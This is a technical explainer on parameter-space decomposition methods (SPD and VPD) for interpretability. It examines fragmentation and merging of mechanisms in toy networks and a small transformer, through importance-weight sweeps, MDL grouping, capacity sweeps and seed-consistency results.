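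$$\hat{x} = \text{ReLU}(W^T I\, W x + b),$$

where $I$ passes the hidden activations on unchanged. It makes no difference to the output, but it is a useful test because the columns of $W$ each serve one input, while $I$ does the same job for all of them.

For the five-input version, Bushnaq and colleagues expected seven subcomponents, five for $W$ and two for $I$, because $I$ has rank two and so needs at least two rank-one pieces. SPD found these seven, and the others were negligible in size. In the 40-input version, it found 40 for $W$ and 10 for $I$, as expected.

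The two pieces of the identity matrix have no individual meaning, because many different pairs have the same sum. For example,

$$I = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\0&0\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}0&1\\0&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

A researcher who looked only at the first piece of the second pair might conclude that the network subtracts one hidden unit from the other. The network as a whole doesn't, because the second piece cancels the subtraction. As with the two pieces of the days-of-the-week rotation, the split is harmless once someone regroups the pieces. Their importances suggest that they belong together, because the network needs both on almost every nonzero input.

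The two pieces may not always be active together. A piece is idle when the hidden activations are perpendicular to the direction it reads, so the importance loss is slightly lower for a pair in which each piece is idle for one of the five inputs. With one input active at a time, the network would then need 1.6 pieces on average instead of 2. This may be why the SPD paper expects "almost all" of the pieces, rather than all, to be important on every input.

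The experiment also tests for harmful fragmentation, because 20 subcomponents are enough to form the ring of pieces described earlier, with one piece for each input and two filler pieces to correct the sum.

Random masks can explain why SPD didn't learn the ring. If the five directions form a regular pentagon and have length 1, the ring adds up to 2.5 times the identity matrix, so the filler has to equal −1.5 times the identity. For an input of size 1, randomly masking the unused pieces would then cause a mean squared error of 0.31 in the hidden layer, while needing one piece fewer would lower the weighted importance loss by only 0.003. A ring would also be hard for the predictors, because a reading of 0.3 could mean either that a piece's own input is weakly active and the network needs the piece, or that a neighboring input is fully active and the network doesn't need it.

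Bushnaq and colleagues suggest using the same test to tune SPD on a language model. A researcher could insert an identity matrix into one of the model's layers and check whether SPD recovers it as a single high-rank mechanism.

### One hundred functions in one, two and three layers

For the compressed-computation network, Bushnaq and colleagues measured each neuron's contribution to each function by multiplying the weight from the function's input to the neuron by the weight from the neuron to the function's output. For every function, SPD found one subcomponent of the input matrix whose contributions closely matched the original network's across all 50 neurons. Some of APD's components had also contained part of a second function, but SPD's did not.

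They repeated the experiment with the neurons spread over two layers and then three:

| Layers | Functions | Neurons in total | Subcomponents available per matrix | Used in each input matrix | Unused in each input matrix | Used in all output matrices together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 50 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 50 |
| 2 | 100 | 50 | 400 | 100 | 300 | 50 |
| 3 | 102 | 51 | 500 | 102 | 398 | 51 |

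The one-layer run is a weak test for splitting in the input matrix because it had exactly as many subcomponents as functions. Splitting one function would have left too few subcomponents for the others. The deeper networks are better evidence, since SPD had hundreds of spare subcomponents and left them unused.

In the two-layer network, the contributions of SPD's subcomponents tended to be slightly larger than the original network's. Bushnaq and colleagues don't know why, though they suspect poorly chosen settings, and they didn't see this with one or three layers. Results for the two- and three-layer networks also varied with the random start, but they don't report how often a run failed. The three-layer decomposition ran for 200,000 training steps, although it had mostly converged after about 70,000.

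APD still has one advantage here, since its components can span several layers from the start. With SPD, the researchers had to combine subcomponents from three input matrices to assemble a function spread over three layers. This was easy because they already knew which input belonged to which function.

Unlike in the input matrices, a single active input typically made many of the 50 output subcomponents important at once, so Bushnaq and colleagues count them as a single mechanism. In the deeper networks, this mechanism spans all the output matrices.

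### Turning the importance weight up and down

Bushnaq and colleagues then varied the weight of the importance loss on the one-layer network. At each of five settings, they switched on one input at a time with a value of 0.75 and recorded the importance of every subcomponent.

At the two lowest settings, the penalty was too small for training to concentrate each function in one subcomponent, so a single input made many subcomponents of the input matrix important. At the middle setting, each function had one subcomponent in the input matrix, and SPD used the expected 50 in the output matrix. Those 50 looked noisy, with each one important for several functions, but only their sum matters, as with the identity matrix.

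At the two highest settings, the output matrix split into about 100 subcomponents, roughly one per function. Many of these also had small importances for other functions. The main importances fell far below 1, and the reconstruction error was high.

A high weight on the importance loss can favor this split. If every input needs all 50 output subcomponents, the importance loss is 50 units per input. With one subcomponent per function, it is little more than one unit for an input that activates one function. If the weight is large enough, this reduction can outweigh the extra reconstruction error.

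A simple calculation shows why the importances also fall. Suppose that removing a subcomponent completely would add $a^2$ to the reconstruction loss. If its importance is $g$, its mask is equally likely to take any value from $g$ to 1, so the average squared error is $a^2(1-g)^2/3$. These experiments used an exponent of 2 in the importance loss. With importance weight $\beta$, the total is

$$\frac{a^2(1-g)^2}{3} + \beta g^2, \qquad \text{which is lowest at} \qquad g = \frac{1}{1 + 3\beta/a^2}.$$

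The best importance is 0.97 when $\beta$ is 1% of $a^2$, and 0.25 when $\beta$ equals $a^2$. Mechanisms with a weak effect on the output have a small $a^2$, so their importances fall first as the weight rises. This calculation fits the SPD paper's advice that the weight is probably too high if no importances reach 1 on most inputs.

The sweep seemed to show a trade-off between two kinds of fragmentation. Setting the weight too low spread functions over several subcomponents of the input matrix, while setting it too high split the output matrix.

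### Masks below zero

Most of the splitting at high weights came from the negative masks mentioned earlier. A method can keep importances between 0 and 1 by clipping predictions outside that range. But the clipped function is flat outside the range, so a subcomponent whose prediction falls below 0 receives no gradient and may never become active again. SPD avoided this by using a slope of 0.01 below zero, so a raw prediction of −5 became an importance of −0.05, and the mask could take any value from −0.05 to 1. Bushnaq and colleagues thought this was safe because multiplying an unused subcomponent by a slightly negative number should not affect the output.

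While developing VPD, Bushnaq and colleagues found that negative masks made training unstable, so they replaced the slope with a straight-through gradient. In the forward calculation, the importance stops at 0, so masks can't be negative. The backward calculation acts as if the slope were still there, so an inactive subcomponent can recover. This artificial slope applies only when it would raise the prediction, because otherwise predictions could drift downward forever. They report that with this change, the spurious splitting at high importance weights "largely disappears".

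The VPD paper doesn't explain how negative masks caused the splitting. One possibility is that they corrected errors without being penalized, because SPD's importance loss used a separate version of the cutoff that counted every negative importance as 0. The output matrix reads from only 50 neurons, so 100 subcomponents must overlap in the directions they read. Slightly negative masks on many of them could have subtracted some of the resulting interference, making a poor decomposition look better than it was.

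The importance weight still matters after the correction. The correction isn't aimed at low weights, where several subcomponents were important for the same function, and the calculation above still predicts low importances when the weight is too high. But much of the apparent trade-off came from an implementation fault rather than from SPD's objective. The VPD paper mentions the improvement in one sentence and doesn't publish a new sweep, so we don't know how much splitting remains at each setting.

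### Is the reference answer right?

The 100-piece output matrix is fragmented only if it is really one mechanism. Researchers disagree about whether it is, and about what the compressed-computation network does.

The random directions that represent the 100 inputs are not quite perpendicular, and their overlaps are typically about 0.03. A residual connection carries the inputs past the neurons to the output, so each output also receives a little of every other input. *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, which the SPD paper cites in an early version, describes this leakage as an unintended "mixing matrix" in the task.

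If the neurons computed 50 functions perfectly and ignored the other 50, the average squared error would be 0.083 per function. The trained network has an error of about 0.06. Its advantage grows with the size of the mixing matrix and disappears without it, and the neurons act mainly along the 50 or so directions where the matrix has its largest eigenvalues. The lower error, which had suggested that the network was fitting 100 functions into 50 neurons, therefore seems to come from correcting the leakage instead.

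When Bushnaq and colleagues announced SPD on the forum LessWrong, a commenter used this analysis to argue that the experiment revealed little about the method. The input matrix reads 100 directions, none of which is a combination of the others. This guarantees that 100 rank-one pieces can reproduce what the matrix does to the inputs, with each piece responding to only one input. The commenter thought the output matrix was the interesting part, but SPD had left it whole.

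An SPD author agreed that the network was "not as great a testbed as we originally hoped" but defended the result for the output matrix. Using a separate piece to read out each function would add a lot of noise, so a network usually does better by applying one linear map to all its neurons. The author had assumed the opposite in theoretical work until Linsefors pointed out the mistake.

Their disagreement also applies to simpler cases like the identity matrix. The commenter expected a linear map acting on five features in superposition to separate into five rank-one pieces, and by that standard SPD merges five mechanisms when it decomposes the identity matrix. The author thought the map should stay whole if the network treats all five features alike, in which case splitting it into five pieces would be fragmentation.

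The commenter also doubted that SPD could find more pieces than the larger dimension of a matrix. None of the toy networks exceeds that limit. The five-input network has a 2-by-5 matrix and five pieces, the 40-input network has a 10-by-40 matrix and 40 pieces, and the compressed-computation network stays well below its limit of 1,000. In reply, Bushnaq and colleagues could cite only a very preliminary decomposition of a tiny language model, which had produced many more live subcomponents than the larger dimension.

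A score for splitting or merging can reverse completely when the reference answer changes. For the output matrix of the one-layer network, the choice is between 100 mechanisms and one:

| Decomposition of the output matrix | If there are 100 mechanisms | If there is one mechanism of rank 50 |
|---|---|---|
| APD, about 100 components | Roughly correct | Fragmented |
| SPD at the middle setting, 50 pieces grouped together | Merged | Correct |
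| SPD at high importance weights, about 100 pieces | Roughly correct | Fragmented |

Two facts favor a single output mechanism without depending on the reference, though neither is conclusive. SPD's 100-piece version had a high reconstruction error, although the low importances could explain much of that. That version also mostly disappeared once the researchers prevented negative masks, which would be surprising if it were the true structure.

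The number of mechanisms in the input matrix is also uncertain, even though APD and SPD agree on 100 pieces. Algebra guarantees that a sparse description exists, and their agreement shows that both methods can find one, but not that the network uses 100 separate mechanisms. If the neurons mainly correct leakage, many of the pieces could serve one shared purpose. The results for the superposition networks don't have this problem because they don't depend on how the compressed-computation network works.

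A retrained version of the network could provide a more reliable reference. It has no residual connection, and its training loss uses the fourth power of each error instead of the square, which penalizes large errors more heavily. This network does seem to compute all 100 functions with its 50 neurons, using a different combination of five to seven neurons for each.

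## Grouping rank-one pieces into whole mechanisms

SPD found 50 pieces in the output matrix of the compressed-computation network but didn't identify them as one mechanism. Bushnaq and colleagues grouped them by eye, since they had a good idea of what the answer should be, and left a general grouping method for later work. A mechanism can have a rank above one or span several matrices, so someone still has to decide which of the rank-one pieces from SPD or VPD belong together.

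A grouping mistake can fragment or merge mechanisms even if every rank-one piece is correct. Grouping also can't repair every earlier mistake. It can't separate two mechanisms that share one rank-one piece, and a method that groups pieces active at the same time won't reunite fragments that do the same job in different contexts, because those fragments are rarely active together.

### A cost for each grouping

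In the VPD paper, Bushnaq and colleagues look for the grouping with the shortest description length, using a cost of the same form as the APD paper's idealized measure. They first turn every causal importance into a yes or no. By default, a subcomponent counts as important on a token if its importance is above 0.01, and a group counts as important if any of its members does. For $k$ groups, the cost is

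$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{MDL}} = \sum_{i=1}^{k} s_i\big(\log_2 k + \alpha\, r_i\big),$$

where $s_i$ is the number of tokens on which group $i$ is important and $r_i$ is its total rank, which is the number of rank-one pieces in it.

The two terms correspond to two people receiving a description of the network. The first wants to know what the network does on a whole dataset, so they receive the full list of components once and then need only $\log_2 k$ bits to identify each component in use on a token. The second wants to know what it does on a single token and has no list, so the description must include the weights, and its length grows with the rank of the components in use.

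The setting $\alpha$ sets the weight of the second description. At $\alpha = 0$, the grouping that takes the fewest bits is a single component containing the whole network, because identifying it takes no bits. A high $\alpha$ penalizes groups that include pieces not needed for the current token.

### Merging pairs until it stops paying

The number of possible groupings is far too large to check them all, so the algorithm builds groups step by step:

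1. Put every subcomponent in a group of its own.
2. For every pair of groups, calculate how much the cost would change if they merged.
3. Rank the pairs from the largest saving to the largest increase, and pick one at random, with a strong preference for the top of the list.
4. Merge that pair and repeat until only one group is left.
5. Go back to the step at which merging stopped lowering the cost and started raising it, and keep the groups from that point.

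The probability of picking a pair is proportional to $e^{-0.2J}$, where $J$ is 0 for the best pair, 1 for the next and so on. The best pair therefore has an 18% chance of being picked, and the top five together have a 63% chance. Bushnaq and colleagues added this randomness because always taking the best pair can lead to a poor final grouping. However, the algorithm never undoes a merge, so an unlucky choice is permanent. A random choice can also increase the quantity being minimized while useful merges remain, so it may be unclear when merging stops helping.

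The formula for the change in cost contains a notational slip. The paper defines $s_{i,j}$ as the number of tokens on which both groups are important, but the formula is correct only if $s_{i,j}$ is the number on which at least one is important. Under the printed definition, every merge would appear to lower the cost.

### Four pieces and three answers

Suppose a decomposition has four rank-one pieces and the data has eight tokens:

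| Piece | Important on tokens |
|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| B | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| C | 2, 3, 4, 5 |
| D | 6, 7, 8 |

With every piece separate, there are 15 uses in total, and identifying one of four components takes 2 bits, so the cost is $30 + 15\alpha$. If A, B and C form one group, that group is important on five tokens and has rank three. D is important on three tokens, and identifying one of two components takes 1 bit, so the cost is $8 + 18\alpha$. The table gives the cost of the main options, with the lowest in bold:

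| Grouping | Cost | $\alpha = 0.5$ | $\alpha = 1$ | $\alpha = 5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C and D separate | $30 + 15\alpha$ | 37.5 | 45.0 | 105.0 |
| AB, C, D | $17.4 + 15\alpha$ | 24.9 | 32.4 | **92.4** |
| ABC, D | $8 + 18\alpha$ | 17.0 | **26.0** | 98.0 |
| ABCD | $32\alpha$ | **16.0** | 32.0 | 160.0 |

A and B end up together at every setting, because joining two pieces that are always important on the same tokens adds nothing to the rank term. C joins them at $\alpha = 1$ but not at $\alpha = 5$. If C is part of the same mechanism as A and B, $\alpha = 5$ fragments that mechanism. If C is a separate mechanism that often happens to be needed at the same time, $\alpha = 1$ merges two mechanisms. The activation patterns don't show which is true.

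### Choosing α

Bushnaq and colleagues offer a rule of thumb for two rank-one pieces that are important equally often. Let $c$ be the probability that one is important on a token where the other is. When $k$ is large, merging them lowers the cost if

$$\alpha < \frac{c}{1-c}\cdot\frac{\log_2 k}{2}.$$

With 10,000 pieces, roughly the number alive in the VPD model, $\alpha = 1$ merges pieces that occur together more than 13% of the time. A threshold of 50% requires an $\alpha$ of about 6.6, and a threshold of 90% requires about 60. A researcher can therefore choose $\alpha$ by deciding how much overlap should count as one mechanism, but the rule doesn't determine how much that should be. Bushnaq and colleagues say they did not sweep $\alpha$ carefully and that their components may not be the best possible grouping.

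The rule gives a different answer when one piece is much more common than the other. Suppose a rare piece is never important without a common one, which is important ten times as often. Merging them is then worthwhile only if $\alpha$ is below about 1.5, because the merged group would include the rare piece on many tokens where it isn't important.

Very rare pieces are a bigger problem. Every merge shortens the list of components, so identifying each of the others takes slightly fewer bits. The full description length includes this saving, but the rule of thumb ignores it. In a model with 10,000 pieces, of which about 205 are in use on each token, one merge saves about 0.03 bits per token across the whole model. That saving is tiny, but so is the penalty for merging two rare pieces. At $\alpha = 6.6$, merging lowers the description length for any two pieces that are each important on fewer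 than about one token in 450, even if they are never important together. The same effect put D in a group with the other three pieces at $\alpha = 0.5$.

This could merge many narrow mechanisms, such as those for individual facts, because a VPD subcomponent counts as alive even if its average importance is barely above one in a million. Giving common components shorter labels than rare ones would largely prevent this. Merging two equally rare pieces that never occur together would then lower the objective only if $\alpha$ were below 1.

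### Always together, or together by chance

Co-activation is evidence for a single mechanism only if the data includes situations in which distinct mechanisms would not activate together. *Making sense of parameter space decomposition* likewise says that the collection of situations has to be sufficiently fine-grained. Two mechanisms that always occur together in the data, like the steering wheel and the speedometer, behave like A and B in the example, so no value of $\alpha$ will separate them.

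Common pieces can also overlap by chance. If two unrelated pieces are each important on 90% of tokens, independently of each other, then $c$ is 0.9, and the algorithm merges them at any $\alpha$ below about 60. Correlation avoids this error because it measures only the overlap beyond chance, which is zero here. *Cross-Layer Clustering for Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* uses the correlation between importance scores to link pieces in different layers, then divides the resulting network into groups. This method recovered the known mechanisms in synthetic models. In small language models, it found groups that seemed to track features such as prominent entities and verb tense, which the paper treats as hypotheses for later causal tests. Correlation still can't separate mechanisms that always occur together.

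### Circuits spread over several tokens

The VPD algorithm compares importances only on the same token, but attention moves information between tokens. In induction, for example, a model that has seen "Mary Smith" earlier in a text predicts "Smith" when it reaches "Mary" again. One part of the attention head, the query, acts on the second "Mary", while another part, the key, acts on the earlier "Smith".

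*Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) reports a case of this in GPT-2 small, using a related decomposition method. In one induction head, a query piece responds to names and a key piece responds to tokens that follow names. Removing both suppresses the head's induction pattern, which is good evidence that they work together. But if they are rarely important on the same token, a method that compares importances token by token has almost no basis for grouping them. Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and give induction as an example. Their detector for "it" followed by a form of "to be" has the same structure, with the key piece responding to "it" and the query piece to the verb.

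Counting co-activation over whole passages would be too crude. VPD used passages of 512 tokens, and a piece that is important on a random 1% of tokens would be important at least once in 99.4% of passages, so almost any two such pieces would seem to occur together. Comparing only pairs of tokens linked by strong attention might work better, since it would match each query with the keys it uses.

### How well co-activation works

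Mayner, in *Functioning coactivation, not Fisher, recovers published residual-MLP mechanisms*, compared ten ways of measuring whether two pieces belong together. The test used 20 decompositions of toy networks with known mechanisms, 15 from SPD and 5 from VPD. Mayner had predicted that a measure based on the Fisher matrix, which compares how the pieces affect the output, would beat co-activation. Instead, co-activation was almost perfect, while the Fisher measure did no better than chance:

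| Measure | Average agreement with the known mechanisms (1 is perfect, 0 is chance) |
|---|---|
| Co-activation, importances left as numbers | 0.992 |
| Co-activation, yes or no with a cutoff of 0.1 | 0.976 |
| Co-activation, yes or no with a cutoff of 0.01 | 0.761 |
| K-FAC | 0.248 |
| Random shuffling | −0.001 |
| Fisher | −0.012 |

VPD's default cutoff of 0.01 may do worse because it treats a piece with a small leftover importance as if the network fully needed it. However, the results varied too much between decompositions to be sure that it does worse.

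Co-activation works unusually well on these toy networks because their inputs switch on rarely and independently, so separate functions seldom overlap. Mayner also built 27 artificial decompositions in which importances carried no useful information about the groups. Co-activation scored about zero on these, and the Fisher measure scored 0.36. Curvature can therefore contain information about grouping that co-activation lacks, but it was a poor substitute for co-activation on the networks that SPD and VPD had actually decomposed.

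Nobody knows the correct groups for the 67-million-parameter VPD model, so Mayner measured how well groups of pieces could reproduce the model's predictions. Groups based on co-activation did better than those based on K-FAC or another gradient measure. They also mattered more for particular behaviors. For the prompt "After lunch, the businesswoman returned to", keeping only the selected co-activation groups restored 99.9% of the model's preference for "her", while keeping only those selected from either of the other two groupings restored almost none of it.

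However, removing the co-activation groups also did more damage to unrelated text. These groups may contain more of the network, or merge several mechanisms, which would make them both more necessary and more disruptive to remove. The experiment is good evidence for preferring co-activation to the alternatives, but much weaker evidence that each group is one mechanism. It also fixed the number of groups separately, at 1,024 for the language model, so it didn't test VPD's use of $\alpha$ to decide when to stop merging.

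There is little other evidence about grouped components in language models. Bushnaq and colleagues found that single subcomponents were usually interpretable by themselves, so they rarely grouped them in their analysis, and most of the VPD paper's results are about individual subcomponents.

### The cost of grouping after training

Grouping the pieces only after training also makes the ablation test stricter than necessary. Two separate rank-one pieces have two masks, $m_1$ and $m_2$, which can take any pair of values in a square. If the pieces formed one component, they would share a mask, which restricts the values to the diagonal $m_1 = m_2$. The training losses test the whole square, although only the diagonal matters if researchers will treat the pieces as a unit.

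Suppose that on some input, one piece moves the output by 1 and the other moves it by −1. As a single component they share one mask, so their combined effect is $m - m = 0$ for every mask value and the component counts as unused. As separate pieces with separate masks, they change the output by $m_1 - m_2$, which can be anything from −1 to 1. VPD then has to treat both as important, which raises the importance loss by up to 2. This is correct if the pieces are two mechanisms that happen to cancel, but too strict if they are two halves of one mechanism.

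The gap widens with rank. A mechanism of rank 50 has a 50-dimensional set of masks when its pieces are separate, but only a line when they are joined. The extra strictness of masking pieces separately could push training toward pieces that are easier to remove individually, or toward more pieces than the description needs.

Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that a future method could form groups during training and apply one mask to each group. This should allow shorter descriptions, but it would weaken the protection against merging. Once two unrelated pieces shared a mask, the ablation test could not remove one without the other, so a wrong group formed early in training might never be detected.

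## Parameter sweeps and repeated runs on a language model

The main published tests that rerun a language model's decomposition with a different setting or random start come from the VPD work, and all use the same small network.

### The network and its main decomposition

Bushnaq and colleagues trained a four-layer transformer with 67 million parameters on part of the Pile, a public collection of text. Each layer has four attention matrices (query, key, value and output) and two matrices in the MLP, the block of neurons that follows attention. They decomposed these 24 matrices, which hold about 28 million of the parameters, and left out the table that converts tokens into activations and back.

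The decomposition could use up to 38,912 subcomponents, divided equally among the layers. At the end of training, 9,972 were alive, meaning their average causal importance was above one in a million. An average token used 205 of them (the L0), counting every subcomponent with a causal importance above zero.

| Layer | Capacity | Alive | In use per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9,728 | 3,709 | 44.6 |
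| 1 | 9,728 | 848 | 18.9 |
| 2 | 9,728 | 1,943 | 49.5 |
| 3 | 9,728 | 3,472 | 92.0 |
| Total | 38,912 | 9,972 | 205.0 |

Each matrix can have a rank of up to 768, but a token uses only eight or nine rank-one pieces per matrix on average, so the description is much smaller than the network. An average alive subcomponent is important on about 2% of tokens, but two in layer 1 that direct attention to recent tokens are important on 96.7% and 99.8%.

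The published dimensions of the transformer that predicts the importances imply about 540 million parameters, eight times as many as the model it helps to decompose. A predictor of this size could easily learn to select a different narrow fragment for each context, so the only real obstacle to fragmentation is the requirement that unused pieces be removable in any combination.

### How well the pieces reproduce the model

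Bushnaq and colleagues measured the model's loss on new text while keeping different parts of the decomposition. They also expressed each loss as "pretraining compute recovered", the share of its original training that the target model needed to reach that loss. All the decomposed versions below leave out the residual component.

| What remains switched on | Loss | Pretraining compute recovered |
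|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Important ones, plus the rest at random strengths | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only those with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Only those with importance above 0.1 | 2.95 | 11.3% |
| Each one scaled by its importance | 2.99 | 9.4% |
| Only those with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

The percentages fall much faster than one would expect from the losses because a model makes most of its progress early in training. The only comparison Bushnaq and colleagues know of is a sparse autoencoder (a sparse dictionary for activations) with 16 million latents, or learned directions. It recovered 10% when it replaced the activations of one layer of GPT-4. VPD recovers 8% to 27% while replacing every layer, but the two models differ so much that the comparison is only rough.

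The original model has a loss of 2.71 and all the subcomponents together have a loss of 2.72, so the subcomponents add up to almost the whole network. Removing the subcomponents that VPD classed as unused raises the loss to 2.94. This increase of 0.22 is more relevant to splitting and merging, because it means those subcomponents together still improve the predictions.

The loss weights would lead us to expect such a gap. At the end of training, the importance and frequency penalties together add about 0.22 per token to the loss, or roughly 0.001 for each subcomponent in use. Training therefore doesn't favor keeping a subcomponent that improves reconstruction by less than that on a given token. About two hundred such small contributions would add up to the missing 0.22. This gives the decomposition a resolution limit, below which we can't tell whether VPD found a mechanism, split it or left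 it out.

Dropping pieces with importances between 0 and 0.1 raises the loss by only 0.01, so they hardly matter for reconstruction. The count of 205 pieces in use per token includes them, so it probably overstates how many contribute substantially.

### More capacity, the same number of pieces

To test for fragmentation, Bushnaq and colleagues repeated the decomposition with 0.5, 2 and 4 times the original capacity, from about 19,000 to 156,000 subcomponents. The number of alive subcomponents stayed between 6,500 and 7,000 in all four runs, including the original. The number used per token and the reconstruction quality also stayed about the same.

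They compared this with transcoders, which are wide, sparse layers trained to replace a model's MLPs. A per-layer transcoder replaces one MLP, while the latents of a cross-layer transcoder can write to several layers. Both kinds used nearly all of their latents with dictionaries of 4,000 and 32,000 latents.

This result is the best evidence so far that VPD doesn't fragment a language model the way sparse dictionaries fragment activations. Bushnaq and colleagues report the same pattern in every model they decomposed with SPD or VPD, including toy networks and a two-layer model trained on simple stories, but they give figures only for this language model.

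### Two counts of alive subcomponents

The main decomposition is also the sweep's run at normal capacity, but its reported count of 9,972 subcomponents differs from the sweep's 6,500 to 7,000 because the two counts use different definitions. The main count includes subcomponents with an average importance above one in a million, while the sweep's count includes those active at least once per million tokens.

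This difference doesn't explain the gap if "active" means any importance above zero. Importance can't exceed 1, so a subcomponent whose average importance is above one in a million must have importance above zero on more than one token in a million. The sweep's count should then be larger.

A higher cutoff for "active" would resolve this. Suppose a subcomponent has an importance of 0.02 on one token in every thousand and zero elsewhere. Its average importance is 20 in a million, so it is alive by the first definition, but it would never be active with a cutoff of 0.1. Bushnaq and colleagues use 0.1 elsewhere in the paper, and they warn that many subcomponents have tiny, meaningless importances that make it hard to choose a cutoff.

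The sweep may also have counted only MLP subcomponents, since the transcoders replaced only MLPs. In layer 1, the attention matrices contain 386 of the 848 alive subcomponents, so leaving out attention could easily remove 3,000 subcomponents across the model. The description of the sweep doesn't specify a cutoff or a set of matrices. Either way, the flat trend is meaningful because all four runs use the same definition, but neither total is a count of the network's mechanisms.

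### Looking for duplicates by direction

A steady count could still hide a reshuffling in which some mechanisms split while others merge. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore compared the directions that the pieces write in runs of different sizes:

1. Take each alive piece in one run. For transcoders this is a latent, and for VPD it is a subcomponent of the MLP's second matrix.
2. Compute the cosine similarity between the direction it writes and the direction each alive piece writes in another run.
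3. Count a match wherever the similarity is above 0.5.
4. Report the share of pieces with more than one match, averaged over layers.

If one broad piece in a small run has several matches in a large run, the large run has probably split it. In the 4,000-latent per-layer transcoder, 57.0% of latents had several matches in the 32,000-latent one. In the smallest VPD run, only 2.7% of subcomponents had several matches in the largest run. Results were similar for cutoffs between 0.3 and 0.7.

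The transcoder result is convincing, but the VPD result is weaker than it looks. Neither subcomponents with no match nor those with exactly one count toward the 2.7%. Many may have no match, because the average best similarity between VPD runs that differ only in their random start is less than 0.5, as described below. The low percentage could therefore mean either that the large run preserved the small run's subcomponents or that it found different ones.

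The test also compares only the directions that pieces write. It would detect a mechanism split into pieces that read different inputs but write the same output, but it could miss a split into pieces that read the same direction and write different ones.

### What a flat count leaves open

The VPD losses do not reward using all the available subcomponents, so adding capacity beyond the number that gives the lowest loss should change nothing. The flat count confirms that training behaves this way, but the level at which it flattens depends on the loss weights. A sweep with too small a frequency weight might also produce a flat count, but at a lower level and with more merging.

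Splitting may have causes other than capacity. SPD produced extra pieces when the importance weight was too high, though most of them disappeared once masks could no longer fall below zero.

All four runs had spare capacity. The smallest had room for about 19,500 subcomponents, around twice the larger of the two alive counts. The margin was tightest in layer 0, where 3,709 subcomponents were alive in the main run and the smallest run had room for 4,864. So the sweep doesn't show whether VPD would merge mechanisms or omit them if capacity were scarce.

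Merges could persist at every capacity. In the comments on Bushnaq and colleagues' post announcing VPD, one participant expected the method to have trouble separating circuits in the same layer if the model used all of them on every token. Spare capacity would not help, because one always-active piece incurs lower penalties than two.

A separate test gives some evidence against widespread merging. Bushnaq and colleagues showed a language model several inputs that used a given subcomponent and one "intruder" that didn't, and asked it to pick out the intruder. Random guessing would succeed 20% of the time. If a subcomponent served unrelated purposes, its inputs would have less in common and the intruder would be harder to find. When importances below 0.1 were ignored, VPD scored about as well as transcoders trained in the usual way. But the score is an average, so a minority of subcomponents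 could still be merged. The test also can't detect fragments, because a fragment that responds only to "brakes on wet roads" would make the intruder very easy to spot.

### Five random starts

Bushnaq and colleagues also repeated the main decomposition with five random seeds, which set the starting values of the subcomponents. The target model stayed the same, so any disagreement between runs comes from the decomposition. For each subcomponent in one run, they found the most similar subcomponent in another, then averaged these similarities. Among thousands of random directions, the best match will have some similarity by chance, so they also computed this average for subcomponents before training.

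| What they compared | Average best similarity | Before training |
|---|---|---|
| Direction written ($U$) | 0.48 | 0.13 |
| Direction read ($V$) | 0.52 | 0.13 |
| Whole rank-one piece | 0.28 | 0.01 |
| Groups of pieces | 0.32 | – |
| Per-layer transcoder, trained on the final output | 0.44 | – |
| Cross-layer transcoder, trained on the final output | 0.35 | – |
| Per-layer transcoder, trained on each layer's activations | 0.81 | – |
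| Cross-layer transcoder, trained on each layer's activations | 0.61 | – |

The agreement is far above chance but low in absolute terms. A similarity of 0.5 corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees. Whole pieces agree less than their separate directions because the similarity of two rank-one matrices is the similarity of their read directions multiplied by the similarity of their write directions.

Transcoders trained to reproduce each layer's activations had much higher agreement between seeds than VPD, even though they split their latents as capacity grew. VPD's count was stable across capacities, but its directions varied between seeds. Consistency in one of these tests is therefore weak evidence of consistency in the other. VPD may be less consistent across seeds because its objective depends mainly on the final output, which leaves more freedom inside the network. The transcoders trained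 on the final output had similarly low agreement.

Some disagreement between seeds would be harmless, because a mechanism with a rank above one can be split into rank-one pieces in many ways that add up to the same matrix, as with the days-of-the-week rotation. However, two random pairs of perpendicular directions in the same plane have an average best similarity of about 0.90. For this ambiguity alone to lower the average to 0.48, a typical mechanism would need a rank of about 20.

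Grouping should also remove this ambiguity, since the correct groups would add up to the same matrices in every run, but it raised the similarity only from 0.28 to 0.32. This result counts against the harmless explanation but isn't decisive, because the grouping method is partly random and its main setting was not carefully tuned.

Alternatively, each run may split or merge mechanisms in different places. This would be more harmful, because a researcher who studied one run might describe a mechanism that the next run splits in two.

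Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that a fixed network might have a family of equally faithful decompositions, just as training has many equally good solutions. That is possible, but they haven't shown that the five runs belong to such a family. One test would be to check whether the pieces from different seeds support the same predictions about the effects of changing the weights.

An average can also hide large differences between subcomponents. A score of 0.48 could mean that every subcomponent has a mediocre match, or that some have excellent matches and others have none. Research on sparse autoencoders suggests that the second pattern is common in them. EleutherAI trained two autoencoders on one layer of a small language model and found that they shared only 53% of their latents, using a similarity cutoff of 0.7. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* reports that the features that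 recur across seeds carry most of the information needed to reconstruct activations and predict text. If VPD is similar, the disagreement may be mostly among weak or rare subcomponents. Weighting the average by how much each subcomponent affects the output would help test this.

### Longer attacks

Protection against fragmentation depends on how well a decomposition withstands the removal of unused subcomponents. Bushnaq and colleagues tested this with an adversary that chose one strength for each subcomponent and applied it across a batch of 128 passages, or 65,536 tokens. They measured the damage as KL divergence, which is zero when the altered model's predictions match the original's.

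| Steps the adversary could take | KL divergence |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.26 |
| 320 | 40.22 |

For scale, Bushnaq and colleagues report that setting all the weight matrices to zero gives a divergence of about 67. A model that treated all 50,277 possible tokens as equally likely would have a divergence of at most 10.8. With 160 steps, the adversary therefore makes the model confidently wrong, and much worse than random guessing, by changing only the parts that VPD marks as unimportant on each token.

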